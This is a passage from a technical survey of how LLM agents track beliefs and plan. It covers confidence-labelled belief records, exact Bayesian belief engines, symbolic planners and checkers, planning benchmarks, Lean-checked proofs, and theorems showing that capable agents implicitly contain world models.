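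In Jiang and colleagues' experiment on simulated household tasks, the structured record helped, but better training examples helped far more. A small model with the full history in its prompt completed 48.5% of tasks after training on successful examples. Replacing the unhelpful actions in those examples with useful ones raised this to 84.5%. Switching from the full history to the structured record raised it further to 90.0% and halved the number of input tokens.

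### Agent-BRACE: claims with confidence labels

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, May 2026) gives the agent a record of its uncertainty and splits the agent into two language models. Both models receive the goal and the latest observation. The belief model also receives the previous record and writes a new one, which the policy model uses to choose an action. Neither model receives the full history, so the prompt stays about the same length however long the game lasts.

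The record is a list of short claims, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The prompt defines the labels largely by the kind of evidence behind a claim. A claim is "confirmed" if the agent observed it this turn, "almost certain" if the agent observed it earlier and has met no contrary evidence since, and "probable" if the agent inferred it from the goal or a strong pattern. The record must cover the agent's location, the exits, the objects that matter to the goal, the inventory and progress on each subgoal, but it must not contain plans.

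In one cooking game, the agent stands in a pantry with a closed door to the south. The record lists the south exit as "possible" and the location of the cookbook as "unknown". After the agent opens the door, the exit becomes "confirmed". Singh and colleagues present this as an example of well-handled uncertainty, and the record does handle the door well. But the labels don't prevent the record from contradicting itself. The game has also told the agent that there is a shelf with nothing on it, yet the record lists the shelf as only "probable", notes that it is empty, and then lists whether it holds any items as "unknown".

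The belief model first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5.4 mini. Singh and colleagues then train both models together by reinforcement learning. The policy model earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores, and falls to zero if the record breaks the format:

- *Tracking* measures whether the update includes what is new and drops what is out of date. If an observation reveals four facts, the record captures three of them, and one of its ten claims is out of date, the score is 3/4 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.675.
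- *Correctness* compares the claims with the true state of the game. A true claim with a badly chosen label gets half credit.
- *Diversity* is higher when the record spreads its claims across the seven labels.
- *Success* rewards records from games that the agent went on to win.

A larger language model judges tracking and correctness. Checking correctness requires the true state of the world, which a game simulator can supply but most real tasks cannot. The diversity score is also odd, because an agent that has explored everything and correctly labels every claim "confirmed" scores zero. This scoring may encourage the model to express unfounded doubts, such as those about the shelf.

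Singh and colleagues trained the agent on one type of game in TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, and tested it on harder games of that type and on two others. They used models with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, both very small by the standards of 2026. The average success rates were:

| Agent | 3B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with raw history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
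| PABU | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| MEM1 | 37.3% | 45.0% |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with an untrained summary as the belief | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with the belief model frozen | 51.3% | 56.7% |

Singh and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with raw history as the strongest trained alternative to Agent-BRACE, although PABU scored slightly higher on the 3B model. Agent-BRACE beat raw history by 14.5 percentage points on the weaker model and 5.3 on the stronger one. On the cooking games, the stronger model did better with raw history (75.5%) than with Agent-BRACE (69.0%). In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Agent-BRACE led by only 30.7% to 27.9%.

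The test with two labels is the best evidence that degrees of confidence matter, because it changed only the number of labels. Going from two labels to seven added 4.5 points on the 3B model and 14 on the 4B model. The much larger gap between Agent-BRACE and the untrained summary is less informative, because it combines the effects of the format and of training the belief model.

When the belief model was frozen and only the policy was trained, Agent-BRACE did worse than an agent with no belief record. It is therefore a hybrid that stores its beliefs outside the weights, where people can read them, but relies on trained weights to update them. People chose the categories and labels, and the model learned to use them through reinforcement learning.

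### How well do the labels match the truth?

Singh and colleagues measured calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that are right. They converted the labels into probabilities, such as 0.75 for "probable", and calculated the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). A perfect score is 0, and assigning 50% to every claim scores 0.25. They found that the score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14.

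Both scores are above the 0.25 baseline, so they are worse than always saying 50%, although the paper describes them as well below it. They are this high partly because the conversion counts "unknown" as a probability of zero, even though a claim may well be true when the agent has no evidence for it. The judge found that 68% of the "unknown" claims were true early on and 54% later. Counting them as 50% would have given each a Brier score of 0.25, instead of averages of 0.68 and 0.54.

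Some of the improvement probably also comes from the agent having seen more of the game. The share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%, and these are the easiest to get right. At least 95% of them were true, as were at least 91% of the "almost certain" claims. So the policy can rely on the top labels, but the bottom ones are much less informative about whether a claim is true.

### The Belief-State Engine: exact probabilities

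Chattopadhayay and Halder's engine, which helped GPT-4o with the Tiger problem, takes the language model out of the update altogether. Ordinary code stores a probability b(s) for every possible state s. After an action a and an observation o, it updates them in two steps:

Prediction: p(s′) = the sum over all s of T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Correction: new b(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × p(s′) / the sum of Z(o | s″, a) × p(s″) over all states s″

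T is the probability that the action turns state s into state s′, and Z is the probability of the observation in the new state. Together they form the world model. The correction step applies Bayes' rule, and the prediction step accounts for changes in the world since the last observation.

Suppose that in the key game someone moves the key to the other room with probability 10% between looks. If the agent's belief in room A is 0.80, the prediction step lowers it to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. A new reading of "A" then raises it to

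(0.8 × 0.74) / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26) ≈ 0.92

Without the prediction step, the result would be 0.94, because the agent would treat its old evidence as fresh.

Chattopadhayay and Halder prove a soundness theorem for the combination of the engine and a language model. The theorem assumes that the belief is a probability distribution over the states and contains all past information relevant to the present state and the next observation. It also assumes that the code can compute each new belief from the old one, the action and the observation, and that the language model chooses its action from the belief alone. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if the prompt also includes the raw history.

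Under these conditions, the agent gets exactly the reward its policy would get in an equivalent problem where the belief is the visible state. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a language model that always opens the left door satisfies every condition. The engine makes it possible to separate errors in tracking the world from errors in choosing what to do.

### Does the agent need exact numbers?

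In the Tiger problem, GPT-4o did better with the engine than with a plain-language tracker, where it wrote notes on its beliefs. But with the tracker, GPT-4o always opened a door immediately, so it never carried a belief from one turn to the next. The comparison therefore can't show whether prose is a poor way to accumulate evidence.

The result may instead show that a decision rule is easier to apply when the probabilities are supplied. The prompt told the model to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward, which after a single reading is to listen again. The model usually listened when it was given the probabilities, but never when it had to write them itself.

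A further run removed the correction step, which left the belief at 50:50. The agent won only one of 25 games, and usually lost because it listened until time ran out. So the agent depended on the table, which was its only source of evidence. Another run removed the prediction step, which should have had no effect because listening doesn't move the tiger. The agent won 23 of 25 games without the step and 21 with it, a difference of 8 percentage points from chance alone. That is about half the engine's 15-point lead over the tracker.

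The second test was a simulated cyberattack on six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, giving 64 possible states. The agent could scan a machine, with some risk of a wrong result, or try to break in. The plain-language tracker had a higher average return than the engine, 7.87 against −2.80, and a better Brier score, 0.78 against 0.91. The difference in returns could easily have been due to chance.

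The engine's world model treated the result of a break-in attempt as uninformative, even though success shows that a machine was vulnerable. This may have hurt the engine's performance. The prompts listed the machines that the agent had already broken into, so the tracker could include this evidence in its notes. The engine's probabilities left it out, so they could be wrong even though the arithmetic was exact.

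### Someone has to choose what to track

The same weakness appears in the key game if the key is in a third room, C, and the readings are random. The engine has probabilities only for rooms A and B, and they always add up to 1. If the agent keeps looking until one room is two readings ahead, this will eventually happen by chance, and the agent will open an empty room with a stated confidence of 94%. The engine raises an alert when an observation is impossible under its model, but a reading of "A" or "B" is always possible.

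Adding "somewhere else" as a third state would help, but a person has to think of it and estimate what the sensor would report in that case. The number of states also doubles with each added machine, so six machines have 64 combinations of vulnerable and secure, and 30 have more than a billion. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest approximations such as a *particle filter*, which tracks a sample of possible worlds instead of all of them. They also suggest learning T and Z from data.

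*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) deliberately sets this problem aside. It uses hand-written states and update rules to test whether an agent benefits from access to a belief at all, and does not present them as a scalable solution.

Labelled claims are more flexible, because the belief model can add a claim about a room that no programmer listed. But Agent-BRACE also relies on people to decide that exits, objects and inventory matter. When Singh and colleagues removed these fixed categories from the 4B version, success fell from 79.3% to 69.3%. They call the drop minor in one place and moderate in another, but it left the agent below reinforcement learning with the raw history, which reached 74.0%. They also removed the examples from GPT-5.4 mini in the same test, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the missing categories.

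## When do symbolic planners and programs predict and plan better than the network alone?

The Belief-State Engine and Agent-BRACE record what is probably true now. To plan, an agent must also predict what its actions would change. A *neurosymbolic system* combines a neural network with symbolic parts, such as a planner, a logic solver or a program. These parts can do some or all of the predicting.

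The symbolic part used for planning is usually a *classical planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Most classical planners read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses two files. The *domain file* lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. The *problem file* lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The domain file is therefore a hand-written world model, much like Soar's application rules. Classical planning assumes that the planner knows the whole state and that every action works, so it can't represent a gripper that drops one block in ten.

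### One tower, four ways to plan

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a tower of five blocks, stacked 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 from the table up. The goal was to get 4 on 1, 1 on 2, and 3 on 5, moving one uncovered block at a time. GPT-4 proposed six moves: 5 to the table, 3 onto 5, 4 to the table, 2 onto 5, 1 onto 2, and 4 onto 1. The fourth move is illegal because block 3 is already on block 5. The plan would have worked if GPT-4 had put block 2 on the table instead.

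Neurosymbolic systems differ in which part chooses the moves and which part predicts their effects:

| System | What chooses the moves | What predicts their effects |
|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | a classical planner | a domain file that a person wrote |
| LLM-Modulo | the language model | a domain file or other tests, which a checker applies |
| WorldCoder, Code World Models | a search algorithm | a program that the language model wrote |
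| RAP | a tree search | the language model |

LLM+P uses the language model only to translate the English description into a problem file and the finished plan back into English. A planner called Fast Downward finds the plan. For the tower, the planner found the correct six moves. It guarantees that its plan obeys the domain file and reaches the goal in the problem file. In its optimal mode, it also guarantees that no shorter plan exists.

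These guarantees don't cover the translation. When GPT-4 wrote the problem file without an example to copy, it invented a term and left out the fact that block 1 was on the table. PDDL treats unlisted facts as false, so the planner would have had no way to pick up block 1. This kind of error is easy to notice because the planner finds no plan. But if GPT-4 had left out the goal "4 on 1", the planner would have returned a valid five-move plan for the wrong problem.

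Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P and GPT-4 alone on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. LLM+P found a correct plan for 97 of the 140 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-4. Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files, and it solved no tasks without an example file to copy.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes LLM-Modulo, in which a language model writes a whole plan and external critics check it. For PDDL problems, the main critic is VAL, a program that steps through the plan and tests each action against the domain file. VAL would reject GPT-4's plan at the fourth move because block 5 was covered, and the scaffold could then report the error and ask for another plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, success rose to 82% in block puzzles of this kind, known as Blocksworld, and to 70% in a delivery domain.

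Any plan that passes VAL is correct under the domain file, regardless of the language model's quality, but nothing guarantees that the model will ever propose a correct plan. A checker also tests only what someone has written it to test. Kambhampati and colleagues built a travel planner with critics that checked constraints such as the budget, and these critics raised the success rate about sixfold. A plan that included a museum visit on a day the museum is closed would still pass if nobody had written a critic for opening hours.

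In WorldCoder, the language model writes an *executable world model*, a Python program that it refines by acting in the environment. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the language model builds a simulation instead of acting as one, so the agent can plan without calling the language model again. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced *Code World Models*, which follow the same approach. A search procedure keeps the versions of the program that best reproduce recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

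A program can reproduce the record and still be incorrect. Suppose the record contains 200 legal moves and no attempt to put a block on a covered block. A program that never checks whether the destination is clear would reproduce all 200 moves, and a planner that used it could return GPT-4's illegal plan.

Still, people can read the program, test it and add the missing rule in one line. WorldCoder can also adapt to a new environment by editing its code, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026). Other projects described in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) turn the written rules of games into Python simulators for tree search. Agents have since written simulators for the unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In one project discussed in *Code World Model* (2026), a language model helps write probabilistic programs for partially observable problems. Such programs could supply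 the odds that people had to give the Belief-State Engine. Simulators save work during planning, but writing and repairing them takes many model calls, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Reasoning via Planning (RAP) uses the language model as the world model, to predict the state that would follow each step. Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that searches more in branches that have looked promising, selects which of these possible paths to explore. RAP can be used where nobody could write down the rules. In a maths problem, for example, a "state" can be the set of conclusions reached so far, as *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) explains.

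RAP doesn't guarantee a correct plan. If the model predicts that block 5 stays clear after block 3 lands on it, the search will explore a future that can't happen. Liu and colleagues tested a related method, Tree of Thoughts, in which GPT-4 listed the possible moves and judged partial plans. It solved one of 20 Blocksworld tasks, while GPT-4 solved six by writing out a plan without searching. Many searches ran out of time, and GPT-4 often failed to notice that a plan had reached the goal.

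### PlanBench in 2023 and 2024

Early language models planned badly without symbolic planners or programs to help them. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. Given the problems in plain English without an example, GPT-4 solved 210, and Claude 3 Opus solved the most, 356.

*Mystery Blocksworld* keeps the same problems but replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading words. To a classical planner, the two versions are identical. None of the models Kambhampati and colleagues tested solved more than one of the renamed problems without an example, and the best result with an example was GPT-4's 26 out of 600. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were recalling roughly suitable plans instead of working them out.

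### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks across eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The language models received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. VAL checked the language models' plans. A second version of the tasks replaced every name with a random string.

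| Planner or model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

So language models can now plan, at least when any valid plan will do. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the renamed tasks also suggest that its success didn't depend on recognising familiar domains. Its reasoning shows that in four of the eight domains it often recognised the domain from its structure, for instance by working out that a nameless grid puzzle was the box-pushing game Sokoban. If it had relied on this, renaming should have hurt it most in the other four domains. But it lost seven tasks in each group, even though it had more to lose in the domains it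 failed to recognise (141 tasks solved under normal names, compared with 104).

The totals combine domains with very different results. In Spanner, where a worker collects tools along a one-way path, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which involves planning work for several exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners also need far less hardware. They often finish within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

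Renaming still badly hurts weaker models and models with little room to reason. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld, and success fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. But it capped the model's output at 2,048 tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed reasoning tokens on the random names. In *EvoPlan* (2026), direct planning with Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, solved none of the Mystery problems or those with gibberish names.

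Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, make a stronger case for learned planning. They enlarged Blocksworld until the classical planners failed. In a series with one goal block per tower, LAMA failed or returned needlessly long plans beyond about 25 goal blocks. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved nothing within 60 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro still found the shortest possible plan in some puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks. It also did so when the puzzles were disguised as abstract graphs, although it began to fail sooner, at about 90 goal blocks.

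But these puzzles suit a solver that knows the trick. In the main series, the shortest plan is always to clear whatever covers each goal block and then build the tower, so its length follows from a simple formula:

number of actions = 2 × (blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

A short program could carry out this strategy perfectly. A general-purpose planner has to find it by search in every puzzle, while a language model may have learned it. Bohnet and colleagues report that the model succeeded on about 58% of this series but found optimal plans for only 21%, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary. They therefore overstate the quality of the plans when they describe successful ones as staying strictly on the optimal line. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, the model succeeded about as often but found the shortest plan only 10% of the time.

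### Does adding a planner still help?

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a planner, rather than comparing them as the tests above did. A language model writes both PDDL files from an English description, a planner solves the problem, and other model calls repair the files. On four PlanBench domains, this raised GPT-5.4's average success from 28% to 98%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without it.

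The large gain for GPT-5.4 warrants some caution, because the much smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same domains without a planner. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse at planning, so something in its set-up, perhaps the amount of reasoning it was allowed, probably lowered its score without the planner. The scoring was also noisy. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the reference answer, and repeated judging of the same plans shifted some scores by up to 12 percentage points.

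The planner also made some results worse. On long Sokoban corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% alone to 20% with PDDL, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. On scheduling and travel problems, which are mainly about satisfying constraints, PDDL helped the strongest models little or not at all. A planner therefore seems most useful when the problem fits its language and the model would otherwise make mistakes over a long sequence of actions.

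Scaffolds without a symbolic planner seem to matter less than the choice of language model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked every plan and action against a hidden domain model. Success varied more between language models than between prompting strategies or agent architectures.

### Language models that write the planner's guide

Finding a shortest plan is harder than finding any plan, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners are still decisively better at it. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) leaves this search to a symbolic planner but has a language model write the planner's *heuristic*, a formula that estimates how far each state is from the goal.

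The planner uses A\*, a search algorithm that finds a shortest plan if its heuristic never overestimates the number of actions remaining. In the five-block tower, every block has to move at least once, and each move takes two actions (picking up and putting down), so an estimate of 10 actions is not too high. The shortest plan takes 12 actions because block 4 has to move twice.

Testing a heuristic on examples can't show that it never overestimates, so GPT-5.6 Sol also had to write a proof in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The proof shows that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than that action's cost. Since the estimate must reach zero by the end of any plan, it can't start higher than the plan's cost. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, determines whether the proof is valid by checking each step.

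The language model did this work once per domain, which took about 70 minutes and cost about $17, and the planner then needed no more model calls. Over 13 domains, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. One domain, Spanner, accounts for more than half of the difference, but LeanPlan still solved more tasks without it. Three of the domains were new, so the model couldn't have seen them in public training data.

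The proofs show that a plan is optimal under the PDDL rules, not that the rules describe the real world. They also depend on assumptions about each domain, which LeanPlan tests before searching. These tests exposed an error in a competition file that listed a floor tile as clear even though a robot was standing on it. The error would have let a second robot drive onto the same tile.

### Proof search and proof checking

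Mathematics shows more clearly which symbolic parts language models have replaced. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which paired a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine derives what follows from a diagram, and the language model suggests new points when the engine can't complete the proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which searches for proof steps in Lean.

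Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at that year's olympiad for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems. People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof's training also used Lean, because DeepMind used each proof that passed the checker to improve the language model.

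A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, by solving five problems without the formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English within the 4.5-hour limit. An OpenAI model solved the same five problems for the same score, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The hand translation and the search through Lean steps were no longer necessary, but the proofs still had to be checked, and the olympiad's own graders checked Gemini's.

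Human graders can't check a proof that is too long to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He made it with the language model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for ideas and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

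The next day, the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof, as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported. Torres lists the four questions that had to be answered:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

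Software can check whether the code compiles and proves the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, just as they have to judge whether a PDDL file describes the intended problem.

### The neurosymbolic case and the reply

Kambhampati and colleagues regard language models as "approximate knowledge sources" that are good at suggesting plans and drafting domain files but can't guarantee that either is correct. They gave two main reasons. A language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the problem is, which they considered incompatible with real reasoning. Language models were also poor at checking their own work. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them. The researchers concluded that something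 outside the model has to ensure correctness.

They also objected to systems such as LLM+P, in which the language model only translates, because a planner can handle only problems that can be expressed in its formal language. Critics can be more varied, and might include a simulator, a budget check, and a language model that judges style.

Researchers who favour end-to-end learning can reply that newer models have overcome the first limitation. A model that reasons before it answers can use more tokens on a harder problem, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when the names were random. They can also argue that a formal language is a handicap, since Gemini won olympiad gold without one and PDDL made Gemini worse at Sokoban. Bohnet and colleagues add that a model can succeed where general-purpose search runs out of time. This position also fits Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit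 more computation eventually beat hand-built knowledge.

The reply is convincing about search, at least when any valid plan is acceptable, but much less so about checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks when the tasks used normal names, and VAL, rather than the model, determined which plans were valid. An operator who acts on a plan without such a check has no guarantee that it will work. Symbolic checking is therefore still worthwhile for models that plan well, while the remaining reasons to use symbolic search are mainly cost and proofs of optimality.

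Checking is weaker when the same language model writes both the plan and the rules for judging it. A model that wrongly puts a block on a covered one in its plan may write the same error into the domain file, and VAL would then approve the illegal plan. The Riemann proof was better protected against this kind of error because Alpöge had to prove a statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, rather than one Claude had written.

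## Must a capable agent have learned a world model?

The language models that rivalled classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' tests had the rules of each domain in their prompts. Most agents aren't given such rules. An agent learned end to end must learn from training whatever it needs to know about the effects of its actions. Engineers can train a separate part of the agent to predict these effects, or a network they trained for another purpose may learn to predict them.

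### World models that engineers train on purpose

MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind published in 2020, learns how a game works instead of receiving its rules. One learned function turns the current position into a *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers. A second predicts the next hidden state and any reward for each candidate move, and a third predicts who will probably win and which moves are worth searching. Monte Carlo tree search, which RAP uses with a language model, then explores these predicted futures. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero had a hand-written simulator of each game. MuZero's training doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the board, only to support the predictions that the search uses, so the hidden state can leave out details that never affect the result.

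The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues also predict hidden states but use the predictions mainly during training. The policy trains on imaginary experience that the world model generates, then acts without a search. DreamerV3 (2023) learned this way, without human demonstrations, to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes a long series of steps.

People still impose some structure on these agents, since they wrote MuZero's search and decided that both systems should have a separate predictor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits of such a predictor, including planning and learning from less experience. But errors in the model limit how well the agent can perform, and accurate models of real surroundings are very hard to learn.

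### World models that nobody asked for

In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict what is on each square from the network's activations. The probes were right about the great majority of squares. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal in that position.

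Richens and colleagues point out that people choose what a probe looks for and usually supply labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the information is in the network, the probe or the two combined. The edits to Othello-GPT reduce this doubt because they changed what the network itself did. But the probes found board positions, which are states rather than predictions of what a move will do. They are closer to the robot's belief about which square it is on than to its knowledge of how often a step succeeds.

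Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding predictions. They studied a network trained to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no separate world model. They decoded from its activations the routes it would push the boxes along, and editing these plans changed its moves.

Language models could acquire world knowledge in a similar way, because text describes many actions and their consequences. A model has to predict an effect to continue "she let go of the cup, and it", and infer an action from its result to continue "the cup was in pieces because she". Zhu explains that the same training objective can therefore teach a model to predict effects, infer causes or choose actions, depending on the text.

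### A good route from a bad map

A network can predict well without having learned a coherent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained GPT-2-style networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. The networks became good at planning routes, but the street maps that the researchers reconstructed from their predictions bore little resemblance to Manhattan. The researchers also tested whether a network treated the same onward routes as possible after two different routes to the same corner, as it should on a real map. Because of the defects in their implied maps, some networks that had navigated almost perfectly often failed to reach their destinations when the researchers forced detours.

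In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that had explored a 625-cell maze at random and planned with whatever model it had formed. When they put a key and a door where this model was accurate, the agent took nearly the shortest route to each. When they put a pen and paper where it was inaccurate, the agent often got stuck in loops. Because they chose the locations based on the model's accuracy, the experiment shows that an agent can be skilled despite a patchy model, but not how often this happens.

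### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that an agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because "the world is its own best model".

Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must stay the same over time. A simple goal is to reach a given state, or take a given action, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence ("clean the kitchen, then return to the charger"), and a goal can include several alternative sequences, of which the agent needs to complete only one. The *depth* of a goal is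 the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

A *bounded goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that takes in the history and a goal, returns an action and meets a minimum standard on every goal up to depth n:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

The number δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent has to succeed at least 48% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or was trained.

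Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable (δ falls) or can handle deeper goals (n rises). For small δ and large n, the error scales as δ/√n + 1/n. One can estimate every transition this way, so the policy contains enough information to build a simulator of the agent's environment.

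### Reading the model from the agent's bets

The proof also gives a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose a robot's gripper drops one block in ten, and a researcher who doesn't know this wants to find the drop rate implied by the robot's policy. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then drop the block at most k times in 100 tries, or press a blue button and then drop it more than k times in 100 tries. Because the robot must press the button first, its choice is a bet on the number of drops. The goal has a depth of 201, with one step for the button and two for each try (making the attempt and getting the required outcome).

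The researcher repeats the offer for different values of k and records only which button the robot would press. The robot never has to carry out the 100 tries. The number of drops follows a binomial distribution, which gives these odds:

| k | At most k drops | More than k drops | Best bet | Bets open to an agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 68% | more | more |
| 9 | 45% | 55% | more | either |
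| 10 | 58% | 42% | at most | either |
| 11 | 70% | 30% | at most | at most |

A perfect agent switches from blue to red at k = 10, and dividing 10 by the 100 tries gives an estimate of 10%. (The published pseudocode subtracts 0.5 from k first, which gives 9.5%.) An agent with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Its first red press must still come at 9, 10 or 11, so the estimate is within one percentage point of the truth. The general bound is looser and guarantees only 4.2 points in this case.

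Rare events are much harder to recover. If the gripper dropped one block in 1,000, a bet on "no drops in 100 tries" would have a 90% chance of success. A perfect agent would therefore press red from the start, as it would if the gripper never failed. Any drop rate below about 0.7% leads to the same bets, so an agent can succeed at goals of this depth without distinguishing a gripper that rarely drops blocks from one that never does.

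Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. For agents that had explored for 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the goals became deeper. For agents that had explored for 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because deeper goals can't reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

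### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues explain why with a second theorem. They consider a *myopic* agent, which is optimal at goals it must reach immediately after its first action but has no guaranteed skill at longer goals. They prove that its policy places no limit on the transition probabilities.

Such an agent only needs to rank its actions. If the goal is to be holding the block at the next step, the agent has to know that closing the gripper works better than pushing, but not whether closing it succeeds 90% or 30% of the time. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, so nobody can infer anything about the odds from the agent's choices. The odds start to matter when the agent has to weigh one long course of action against another.

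### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can observe their entire environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

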